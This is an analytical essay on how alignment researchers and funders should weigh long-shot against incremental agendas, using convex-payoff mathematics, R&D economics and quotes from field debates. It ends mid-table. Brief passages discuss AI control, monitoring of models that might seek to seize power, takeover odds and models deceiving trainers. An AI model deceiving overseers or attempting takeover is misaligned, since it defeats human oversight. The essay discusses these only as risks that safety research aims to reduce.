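# Convex payoffs and the case for long-shot alignment research agendas

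## The question, and the research field it concerns

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. It is motivated by the fear of misalignment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research, warned in 2025 that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people along the way. Researchers disagree about how to prevent this. Some do incremental work, which they expect to reduce risk by small but fairly reliable amounts. Others pursue long shots, which have a low chance of success but a very large payoff if they succeed. Researchers have long disputed how to divide effort between the two, and the dispute came up again in May 2026 on LessWrong, a public web forum where alignment researchers debate.

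Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, wrote that he would like the median researcher in AI safety to be "much more ambitious" in picking problems. AI safety is the field of preventing harm from AI, and most of this dispute concerns the part of it called alignment. Braun thought that jobs and funding pushed people away from ambition, and he thanked those whose ambitious research had not succeeded. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does applied alignment research, disagreed. He found LessWrong readers "overall too enthusiastic and credulous about novel ambitious research directions", and could think of no ambitious direction that he wished the field rewarded more. He was glad, given what could be known beforehand, that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, had tried its agenda, but he was much harsher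 about interpretability. He also agreed that jobs at AI companies pull people towards whatever problem is pressing at the moment, but he did not think funders did the same.

Braun then clarified that by ambitious work he meant work on fundamental problems whose solution would bring a step change in people's ability to control or guide AI. He guessed that the expected value of such work (its average result, weighting each outcome by its probability) exceeds that of incremental work by more than Shlegeris believes. Neither quantified the gap. Another participant objected that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, perhaps new to research, and should not be more ambitious. Braun largely conceded this and encouraged newcomers to take on narrow problems. The remaining disagreement is therefore about experienced researchers and the funders who decide what those researchers can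 afford to try.

### The agendas, and who pays for them

A research agenda is a sustained line of work that rests on shared assumptions about how to achieve alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists dozens. Six of them matter most for the argument about long shots:

- Training on human or AI feedback: developers reward a model for outputs that people, or other AI models, rate highly.
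- Interpretability: researchers work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour.
- Debate: AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.
- Agent foundations: researchers look for mathematical and philosophical accounts of agents, goals and concepts, from which someone could eventually design a safe system.
- Heuristic arguments: researchers, chiefly at ARC, try to write formal explanations of a neural network that predict its rare and extreme behaviour without waiting for it to occur.
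- Brain-inspired approaches: researchers try to identify the brain circuits behind human social and moral instincts and adapt them for AI.

Effort is spread very unevenly across alignment research agendas. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff work on the family of methods that includes training on feedback, and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, the most thorough kind of interpretability. It estimated one to ten people for heuristic arguments and one to five for brain-inspired safety. These numbers are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and described themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of the areas they covered.

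They are also hard to reconcile with the other recent count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff in 67 active organisations, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. That total includes only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and several commenters thought these company figures were too low. Much of the difference between the counts presumably depends on whether they include company staff who train commercial models to behave well. Counting those staff as alignment researchers gives one enormous agenda and many tiny ones, while excluding them gives a small field with people spread more evenly across agendas.

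AI companies employ many of these people, although Arb Research put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of the five large developers it compared. Nonprofits such as Redwood and ARC also do research, as do university groups, often with foundation money. For example, a team from Waterloo and Carleton received $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). The British government stands out among governments for its AI Security Institute, which had about 50 technical safety staff in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* count and also funds outside research.

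The companies pay for their own teams. The largest foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and growing the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. One of its grantmakers, replying to Braun in the LessWrong thread, could quickly think of about $40 million in a year's grants for mathematically ambitious safety work.

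More money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, and Anthropic has since done so. Relying on these fortunes also ties the budget for safety research to the share prices of the companies whose systems the researchers study. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the big individual donors, like AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, are heavily exposed to AI.

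For now, though, the shortage of people is a tighter constraint than money. Coefficient Giving describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on what it can do. The question about long shots is therefore largely about where a few hundred skilled people should spend their next several years.

### The argument for long shots

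AE Studio, a software consultancy with its own alignment team, argued for long-shot alignment research in December 2023. It wrote that it had learned from its earlier work on brain-computer interfaces that the most promising projects often have low odds of success and an extremely high upside. It worried that the dominant alignment agendas had reached local maxima, where small changes bring no improvement even though better approaches exist elsewhere, and it proposed taking "many shots on goal". AE Studio still argues on its website that any single neglected idea will probably not be the answer, but that a group that tries many has much better odds of finding it. The company uses this argument to attract staff and funders, so it is advocacy, but it is also about the clearest short statement of the view.

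The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, give a 64% chance that at least one works. Getting from there to advice about where to put people takes several further assumptions, and the full argument looks like this:

1. The payoff is convex. It rises faster and faster as results improve, so a wider spread of possible results raises its average.
2. One success is enough. If a single agenda solves alignment, the failure of all the others costs only the effort that went into them.
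3. Popular agendas are crowded and fail together. Another researcher adds little to them, and because they share assumptions, one false assumption could defeat several at once.
4. Researchers and funders can recognise promising long shots before the results are in.
5. Long shots that fail do little harm.
6. There is time for them to pay off.

The conclusion is supposed to be that the next researcher or dollar should go to an unpopular long shot rather than to incremental work.

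Several of these premises are disputed, sometimes by people who favor the conclusion. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an older LessWrong post, complains that the field has put "all our eggs in a few approach baskets" and calls for many more schools of thought. But it concedes that the field may lack the resources or time for a hits-based strategy, which accepts many failures because a few successes should produce most of the good. Resources are much less of a concern now that one foundation expects to commit a billion dollars in a year. Time is more of a concern, because AI capable of transforming society may arrive within the next few years, which Coefficient Giving cites as a main reason for its haste. That would be too soon for an agenda that needs twenty years of theory.

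*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, argues that anyone comparing agendas should also ask whether success might be bad for the world. On this view, making many bets is wise only if each has a limited downside. AE Studio had already conceded part of this point, noting that brain-computer interfaces that make alignment researchers more competent could do the same for people with bad intentions.

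Braun supports ambitious research, but he thinks ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they typically lack good short-term milestones. This is awkward for his position, because if nobody can tell a good long shot from a bad one, the relevant success rate is that of the average long shot, which could be far below 5%.

People also draw conclusions of different strength from the argument. In 2023 AE Studio asked for a diversified set of neglected approaches alongside the dominant ones, which fairly weak versions of the premises would support. Braun's wish concerned the median researcher, so fulfilling it would mean changing what the typical person in the field works on. The premises would then have to hold for hundreds of people at once, not just for the first few who pick the most promising unexplored ideas.

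### Risky, unpopular, ambitious, neglected

Braun admitted that in his original post he had thanked two groups as if they were one: people who give up pay and credit for research they believe in, and people who attack fundamental problems. Someone in the first group may be doing entirely incremental work. AE Studio's "neglected approaches" label has a similar problem, since most of the ideas the company applies it to are also improbable and unfashionable.

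The question involves at least four properties of a research agenda. An agenda is risky if it may well fail, unpopular if few researchers choose it, ambitious if it aims at a large advance rather than a small one, and neglected if it receives little effort relative to its promise.

A popular research agenda can look safe and still be risky. Hundreds of people work on training models with feedback, and it is probably a fairly safe way to improve today's products. But as a complete solution to alignment it is a bet like the other agendas, because it would have to carry over to much more capable systems. Arb Research lists many assumptions that supporters of the agenda have to make to expect that, including that models find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice and that they learn concepts much like human ones.

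Unambitious research can also be risky. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can try to read. Braun classes minor improvements to this tool as incremental, but they can easily turn out to be worthless if the tool itself proves to be of little use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks, though Arb Research still estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on them.

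Ambitious research can attract plenty of money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind debate. That programme is not neglected, whatever its odds of success. By contrast, Arb Research estimated that only 5 to 20 people were working on defending AI systems against poisoned training data, though that work has a modest, practical aim.

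"Unpopular" and "neglected" are the hardest pair to separate, because the difference depends on how promising an agenda is, which is usually what people are arguing about. Few researchers work on agent foundations. Braun lists it among the ambitious work that he thinks is or was of high expected value, so to him the small headcount looks like neglect. Someone replying in the same thread saw no reason to encourage more of it, and on that view the headcount is about right. The two could agree about the agenda's staff and budget and still disagree about whether it is neglected.

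If Steven Byrnes's brain-inspired research is neglected, it may lack people more than grants. The Astera Institute, a private research funder, supports it, but Braun reckons that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing something less ambitious, and almost nobody else has taken up the agenda. Another grant programme would not necessarily attract more researchers.

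Convexity is a reason to value a wide spread of results, so it favours risky agendas if their best results are good enough. Crowding is a reason to favour neglected agendas. Unpopularity alone supports neither conclusion, and it can count against an agenda, since researchers sometimes avoid an idea because they have looked at it closely and found it weak. Anyone who argues that an agenda is a good bet because hardly anyone works on it also needs a separate reason to think it could work.

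## Convex payoffs: when uneven prospects are worth more than steady ones

Suppose the value of a research result is the square of its quality. A steady project that always scores 1 for quality is worth 1. A project that scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half has the same average quality, but its average value is 2, because the good result is worth 4. If value were instead the square root of quality, the steady project would still be worth 1, but the uneven one would be worth only about 0.7 on average. The same spread in quality can therefore raise or lower a project's average value, depending on how quality translates into value.

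The square is a convex function. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. In 1906 the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved the general rule behind the example. Let X be an uncertain result, φ the convex function that turns results into value, and E the expected value. Then:

E[φ(X)] ≥ φ(E[X])

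For a convex payoff, the average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff of the average result. The inequality is reversed for a concave payoff.

Jensen's inequality doesn't give the size of the difference. Liao and Berg (2017) put bounds on it in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* by showing that it equals the variance of the results multiplied by a number that depends on how sharply the payoff curves. When the payoff is the square of the result, that number is 1 everywhere, so the difference in the example equals the variance, which is also 1. The difference is zero if the result is certain or the payoff is a straight line. A funder for whom a result twice as good is worth exactly twice as much should therefore consider only the average result, not the spread.

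### Payoffs with a bar

A payoff can be convex without curving smoothly. A call option, for example, gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the strike price is $50, the option pays $10 when the share ends at $60 and nothing when it ends at $40 or $5. The payoff is flat up to the strike price and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex.

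The economist Robert Merton proved in 1973 that making the share riskier never lowers the value of such an option. "Riskier" here means moving probability from the middle of the distribution out to both sides while keeping the average the same. This shift can add value on the upside and costs the holder nothing on the downside, where the payoff is already flat.

Extra risk never lowers an option's value, but it doesn't always raise it, as Rasmusen (2007) points out in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* Suppose a share stands at $40 and some probability moves from around that price to the ranges $10–15 and $45–49. The share is now riskier, but an option with a strike price of $50 is worth the same as before. Variance is an even worse guide, because an option on the share with higher variance can be worth less. Rasmusen compares a share that ends at 7 with probability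 80% and at 12 with probability 20% with another that ends at 0 with probability 20% and at 10 with probability 80%. Both average 8, and the second has four times the variance. But an option to buy at 11 is worth 0.2 on the first share and nothing on the second, which never gets above 10. Similarly, a research agenda whose results range from useless to mediocre has no option value, even though its results vary widely.

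Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, applied this reasoning to research. *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (Taleb, 2012) gives the payoff of trial and error as max(x, 0), where x is the outcome of a trial, because researchers keep what works and discard the rest. His examples include a cook who adds a spice to hummus and keeps it only if the taste improves, and the search for the first antimicrobial drugs, in which Gerhard Domagk and others tested hundreds of substances, including dyes, without much understanding of the biology. Taleb concludes that funders should divide their money equally among as many cheap trials as they can.

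His argument depends on errors being small or harmless, and simon, a donor writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this holds for AI safety research. The argument also treats a gain as equally valuable in all circumstances. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, showed that Merton's result can fail when gains are worth more in some circumstances than in others. An option may pay most when its holder is already rich and needs the money least, so extra risk in the share may not make the option more valuable. An alignment agenda could have the same defect if it succeeded mainly in worlds where alignment turned out to be easy and other methods would have worked anyway.

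An option pays more the further the share price rises above the strike price. Alignment could instead be pass or fail, with a method either good enough for a given AI system or not. Two hypothetical agendas with normally distributed results show how much this difference matters. The steady agenda has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, written N(1, 0.5²). The long shot has a lower mean but a much wider spread, N(0, 2²).

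If the problem is hard and a result has to reach 3, the steady agenda succeeds only with a result at least four standard deviations above its average, which happens 0.003% of the time. The long shot needs a result only one and a half standard deviations above its average, which happens 6.7% of the time. If the problem is easy and 0.5 is enough, the steady agenda succeeds 84% of the time and the long shot 40%. At a threshold of about 1.33, each has a 25% chance of success.

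With a pass-or-fail payoff, whether a wider spread of outcomes is better depends on how hard the problem is. The payoff jumps at the passing threshold and stays flat above it, so it is not convex over its whole range. An agenda that falls short on average needs spread to have any chance of passing, but spread adds a risk of failure to an agenda that would otherwise pass comfortably.

Results beyond the bar may also have value. If value grows with the distance above the bar, as with an option, the long shot has a slightly higher average payoff even at the easy bar of 0.5, at 0.57 against 0.54. It passes less than half as often but by a much larger margin. Two people could agree on every probability and still rank the agendas differently because only one of them values a solution that is far better than necessary.

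The figures are also very sensitive to the assumed spread. If the long shot's standard deviation were 1 rather than 2, its chance of reaching 3 would drop from 6.7% to 0.13%. Nobody has a good way to measure that spread for a real alignment agenda. The normal distribution may also be the wrong choice. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the top tenth of innovations brought in between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples he and a colleague studied. If alignment results are that lopsided, a normal distribution understates the chance of very large successes, though this could be true of some incremental agendas as well.

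### The best of several tries

A wide spread of outcomes becomes more attractive when a field can make several attempts and use only the best. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten steady agendas would therefore average 1 + 1.54 × 0.5, or about 1.8, while the best of ten long shots would average 0 + 1.54 × 2, or about 3.1.

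| Number of tries | Expected best of the steady agendas | Expected best of the long shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The steady agendas do better than the long shots with one or two tries, but worse with three or more. A researcher choosing what to work on for the next five years has one try, while a foundation making ten grants has ten. This may explain some of the disagreement over how ambitious research should be, although a researcher who cares only about the field's best result should reason like the foundation.

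Making several attempts also shrinks the long shots' disadvantage when the bar is low. With ten attempts and a bar of 0.5, at least one long shot passes 99.4% of the time, while the steady agendas almost always pass. With the bar at 3, there is a 50% chance that at least one of ten long shots passes, compared with only about 0.03% for ten steady agendas.

These numbers hold only if someone can tell which of the ten results is best. If the error in judging a finished long shot is as large as the spread of the long shots' results, the expected quality of the one that looks best falls from 3.1 to 2.2. The long shots are still better, because the same error cuts the steady agendas from 1.8 to 1.2, but the gain from having many tries is smaller. The gain also shrinks if the long shots tend to do well or badly together. A correlation of one half between their results would lower their expected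 best from 3.1 to 2.2, even with no error in judging them.

Economists worked out much of this for weapons research during the Cold War. In 1961 Richard Nelson, then studying Air Force research policy at the RAND Corporation, published *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development*. Scherer recounts its central example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will turn out well. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months.

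With one prototype, the whole programme has an expected cost of $90 million and an expected time of 58 months. Building two prototypes side by side reduces these to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a bad design. A third raises the expected cost to about $91 million but cuts the expected time to between 46 and 47 months. If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, three is the best number. Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts."

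Scherer objects that Nelson left out a sequential option, in which the Air Force builds up to three prototypes one at a time and stops when one is good. This lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. At Nelson's price of $1 million a month, building three at once is still best. If a month were worth less than about $500,000, building one at a time would be best. The case for pursuing many alignment agendas at once, rather than in sequence, therefore depends partly on delay doing serious harm.

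In Scherer's calculations, the best number of attempts rises with the value of success. It also rises as each attempt becomes less likely to work, provided that trying remains worthwhile. In one example, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings $25,000 a year for more than two decades. If all the experiments have to run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If they can be spread over two years, stopping early after a success, planning for 174 is more profitable and raises the chance to 83%. Further stages add little profit.

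The best-known case is the American atomic bomb programme. In May 1942 officials were backing five ways of producing the material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the planned centrifuge plant less than a year later because the method had proved intractable. A programme that backed only the apparent leader could easily have picked the wrong one.

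Nelson's argument supports trying a variety of approaches, but not long shots in particular. Every fighter design in the example has the same chance of turning out well, and the second prototype is worth building because of what the first might reveal. The argument also concerns the early stages of research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when a prototype is cheap compared with the complete system. The first stage of a theoretical alignment agenda fits these conditions fairly well, since it costs a few salaries. Developing every such agenda into a method that works on the largest AI models would be far more expensive, and in Nelson's model the Air Force completes only one design.

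### Which to try first

If the attempts have to come one after another, someone has to choose the order. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each holds an uncertain reward X and costs a known amount to open. Pandora can stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the best reward she has found.

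The solution gives each box a number z, its reservation price. Suppose that Pandora already holds a reward worth z. Opening another box helps her only if its contents are worth more than z, so the average benefit of opening it is E[max(X − z, 0)]. The reservation price is the value of z at which this benefit just equals the cost:

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of z and stop once she holds a reward larger than the z of every box still closed. The bracketed expression has the same form as the payoff of a call option with strike price z, so this rule also favours spread. A box's place in the order does not depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, because Pandora can always go on to another box.

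Suppose each box costs 0.1 to open. A box that is certain to hold 1 has a z of 0.9. A box with a 10% chance of holding 8, and otherwise nothing, has a z of 7, because 0.1 × (8 − 7) = 0.1. Pandora should open the long shot first even though its average reward is only 0.8. At the same cost, the two imaginary agendas have a z of about 1.2 for the steady one and 2.5 for the long shot.

The gain from the right order can be tiny. Opening the long shot first, and the sure box only if the long shot fails, is worth 1.51 on average after costs, compared with 1.50 for opening the sure box first and then the long shot. Pandora saves only the 0.1 cost of the sure box, in the one case out of ten where the long shot pays off. If she can open just one box, the sure one is worth 0.9 and the long shot 0.7.

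Weitzman's example has the same pattern. A company is considering two ways of making a product more cheaply. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, attributes this advantage to the company learning more about what to do next from omega's result.

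Weitzman called low-probability, high-payoff projects "prime candidates for early investigation", but the rule assumes that the searcher can go on to other projects afterwards, so it supports long-shot alignment research only where that holds. When the company in Weitzman's example can develop only one technology, he recommends alpha, the less risky one. A firm deadline also shifts the best choice towards less risky projects.

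The rule also assumes that research yields no benefits until the search ends. Weitzman notes that if a cheap, low-risk project brings modest benefits in the meantime, it may be right to start with it even though something else will probably replace it. This is a reasonable argument for incremental alignment work, much of which makes present AI systems somewhat safer while researchers look for something better.

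A further assumption is that Pandora cannot keep the contents of a box without first paying to look inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped this assumption and found that both the best order for opening boxes and the right time to stop can change. AI developers are arguably closer to this version of the problem, since a company can use an alignment method on a more capable model without first checking whether it still works. This saves the company the effort of checking, but the method may be worse than it thought.

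### When an agenda simply works or fails

The most serious objection to using convexity in this debate comes from a special case in Weitzman's paper. Suppose that an agenda either works, with probability p, or achieves nothing. Success is worth R, and trying costs c. The reservation price is then:

z = R − c/p

If success is worth the same whichever agenda achieves it, R is the same for all of them and only c/p differs. The best agenda to try next is the one with the highest probability of success per dollar. With R at 100 and c at 1, an agenda with a 20% chance has a z of 95, and one with a 5% chance has a z of 80. To match the first, the second would have to cost a quarter as much, or 0.25. In the earlier example, the box with a 10% chance of holding 8 did well despite its low probability, because its prize was eight times as large as the sure one.

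Variance has no separate role here either. If an agenda succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails, the variance of its payoff is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. A 5% long shot therefore has less variance than a coin toss for the same prize. People who call it high-variance usually mean that the prize is large relative to the average payoff, but in this model every competing agenda has the same prize.

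This also weakens Taleb's reply to critics who compare backing many improbable projects to buying lottery tickets. He argues that lottery tickets are overpriced and have a known maximum prize, whereas the possible gains from research have no known limit. That is a fair answer for drugs or new industries, but when the goal is to solve one particular problem, the gain is limited to the value of solving it.

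Supporters of long shots can fairly reply that spread helps determine p. In the threshold example, the long shot has a 6.7% chance on the hard problem because of its spread, while the steady agenda has almost none. But an estimate of p that uses the spread already includes this advantage, so treating spread as an extra point in the long shot's favour would count it twice. Supporters need to show that long shots have a higher chance of success per dollar than incremental agendas. That could well be true if alignment is very hard, and it is probably false if alignment is easy.

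Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so suppose that the bar is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, that one success is enough, and that the agendas succeed or fail independently once the bar is fixed. A funder who can back only one agenda should choose the steady one, which has a 42% chance of success against 23% for the long shot. With three agendas, the chances are 50% for three steady ones, 49% for three long shots, and 54% for one steady agenda and two long shots. The steady agenda will probably succeed if the bar is 0.5, so the long shots add more if it is 3. The improvement is modest, and it comes from covering both possibilities rather than from long shots being better in general.

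Extra successes also bring diminishing returns. If one is enough, another agenda helps only when it works and all the others fail. The first of the twenty independent 5% attempts described earlier adds five percentage points to the chance of at least one success, and the twentieth adds only 1.9. Two independent agendas with a 40% chance each would give the same 64% chance as all twenty long shots, so the long shots would be cheaper only if each cost less than a tenth as much as a 40% agenda.

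Overlap between agendas can matter more than any of this. Suppose the leading agenda has a 50% chance of working. A second agenda with a 30% chance adds nothing to the chance that at least one works if it works only when the leading one does. A 5% long shot that succeeds or fails independently of the leading agenda adds 2.5 percentage points.

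## Is one success enough? Best shot, sum and weakest link

Twenty independent 5% long shots will probably produce at least one success, but one may not be enough. A working agenda might solve alignment outright, remove only part of the danger, or solve one of several problems that all need solving. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished these three cases in a 1983 study of public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone once someone has provided them.

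Let x₁ to xₙ be what n people contribute, and X what their community ends up with. Hirshleifer's three rules are:

- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves the city.
- Sum: X = x₁ + … + xₙ. Households pay into a common fund, and every dollar counts the same.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Each islander builds a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest one.

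Suppose two steady agendas each score 1 for certain, while two uneven ones each independently score 0 or 2 with equal probability. All four score 1 on average, but the value of each pair depends on whether we count its best score, the sum of its scores or its worst score.

| Rule | Two steady agendas | Two uneven agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0.5 |

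When only the better of two results counts, the payoff is their maximum, which is a convex function, so spread helps, by Jensen's inequality. When the worse result decides, the payoff is their minimum, which is concave, so spread hurts. If the results are added together, the payoff is linear and its expected value depends only on their averages.

Many real cases fall somewhere between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

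X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every contribution has a weight of 1, the result is the sum. If only the smallest contribution counts, the result is the weakest link, and if only the largest counts, it is the best shot. Cornes (2007) calls the milder versions of these last two "weaker link" and "better shot". If the better of two agendas has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of one half, the uneven pair is worth 1.75 on average and the steady pair 1.5. Spread still helps, but half as much as when the second agenda counts for nothing.

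### Shots at the central problem

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its work on agent foundations. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he went through the field's main plans and asked what each would achieve if it succeeded. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will spread quickly to many new domains, while whatever had kept it aligned will not spread as far. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and asks whether each plan would keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through it.

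Most plans fail his test. Training AI systems to be truthful, for example, assumes that developers can already hold a very capable system to some goal, which Soares thinks is the hard part. He is more favorable to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to sort the world into the same basic concepts, which researchers could learn to find inside an AI. Soares doubts the hypothesis and does not expect the work to succeed, but he welcomes it because success would solve a big part of the problem.

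Under a best-shot rule, an agenda's chance of reaching its own goal matters only if reaching that goal would count as success. Soares thinks most of the field isn't pursuing goals that would. He wrote that if a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas were, even ones he personally doubted, he would start to think the odds were favourable. If a hundred agendas were fully independent, each would need only a 0.7% chance of working to give an even chance that at least one does. But independence is a demanding condition, and few fields contain a hundred ideas that have nothing important in common.

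Soares also calls a solution to this problem "necessary but not sufficient", so he does not hold a pure best-shot view. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he separates how to aim a powerful AI at all from where to aim it, and considers the first much harder. One success might settle how to aim it, but other things would still have to go right.

### Many small reductions in risk

Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, does not depend on any one method succeeding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. First, developers try to build an aligned model through robust training and through oversight that other AI systems help to carry out. Second, they monitor the model and limit what it can access, so that it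 can do less harm if the training has failed. Interpretability could strengthen these defences, and developers would combine these methods into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Suppose training fails to prevent 30% of a model's dangerous actions and monitoring misses 30% of those, so 9% get through. Halving either failure rate cuts this to 4.5%. The rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and every layer contributes something. A wider spread in a monitor's possible miss rates doesn't change the average here if the mean miss rate stays the same. A monitor that is equally likely to miss nothing or 60% also lets through 9% on average, provided it isn't worse in the cases where training has failed.

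Shlegeris chooses his research similarly. He imagines that an AI company has to use a powerful system soon, works out what the company would do to control it, and looks for research that would improve the plan. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover under such a plan at 10–20%, which he called totally unacceptable, and he thought people should aim for enough coordination to reduce it to about 1%. He also thought a company might stay safe even if its AI systems wanted to seize power, as long as they failed. On this view, a technique that cuts the risk from 15% to 14% is a real achievement, even though it doesn't solve the whole problem.

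Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the fullest argument for marginal progress in *Success without dignity* (2023). He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover even if the alignment field stopped growing and had no surprising insights. Companies could train AI "watchdogs" to point out dangers in other AI systems, test their models aggressively, and perhaps train them on their own internal states. Each measure would be imperfect but might still help, just as a bed net with holes may still prevent malaria. On this view "every little bit" helps, including work on standards and security and a good reputation with regulators.

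Karnofsky contrasts this with the belief that only a miracle can save the situation, so nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with new ideas. He suspects this belief suits people who would rather do deep intellectual work than deal with public relations. That may be true of some of them, but it isn't evidence of how hard alignment is. His better point is that revolutionary ideas are rarely all that matters for any goal, especially when time is short.

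He says himself that his picture needs luck. It works best if aligning AI of roughly human ability is fairly easy, but he thinks this could plausibly be "fiendishly hard". Long shots also have a place in his picture. He thinks one development that could make the later stages safe is a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, which is what ARC is looking for.

### When every part has to work

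In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, divides the problem in two. He describes outer alignment as overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as getting a system to behave well for the right reasons, so that it continues to do so where nobody can check. If both are necessary, a perfect solution to one cannot make up for a failure in the other.

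A portfolio of long shots is much less likely to succeed when several problems must all be solved. Suppose alignment consists of three separate problems and each agenda independently has a 5% chance of solving the one it addresses. With one agenda on each problem, the chance of solving all three is about one in 8,000. With twenty on each, it is 26%, but that takes sixty agendas in total.

Where the next agenda goes also matters a lot. If two of the problems have twenty agendas each and the third has only one, the overall chance is 2.1%. A second agenda on the third problem raises it to 4.0%, while a twenty-first on one of the others barely changes it. Hirshleifer found the same pattern in contributions to a weakest-link good, where neither of two people gains anything by giving more than the other. So weakest-link reasoning is a reason to back long shots if they are the only ideas for the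 least developed problem.

The weakest link could also be a company. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, pointed out that leading AI developers now work in several countries and argued that people are only as safe as the least safe model. If so, an alignment method that works well at one company does little good until the others adopt it. Methods that are cheap and easy to copy would then have an advantage, whether they come from incremental work or from a long shot.

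The weakest-link rule is probably too strict here. A badly aligned model with modest abilities may not be able to do much damage, and Karnofsky thinks that aligned AI systems could hold misaligned ones in check if they greatly outnumbered them. An alignment method could therefore bring much of its benefit once most developers use it, even if some do not. This is closer to Cornes's weaker-link case than to a strict weakest-link one.

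### What a small improvement is worth

Even if every contribution counts, a small one may be worth very little when success is already almost certain or almost hopeless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, believed in 2022 that humanity was close to hopeless. To keep people motivated, he suggested that they measure progress by the log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

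An even chance has log odds of 0, a chance of 88% has log odds of 2, and a chance of 1.8% has log odds of −4. Plotted against log odds, the chance of survival forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

The table compares three hypothetical projects. The steady project adds one unit of log odds for certain. The gamble is equally likely to add two units or subtract two. The long shot has a 10% chance of adding ten units, which in most cases amounts to solving the problem, and otherwise changes nothing.

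| Starting chance | After the steady project | After the gamble | After the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (log odds −4) | 4.7% | 6.1% | 11.6% |
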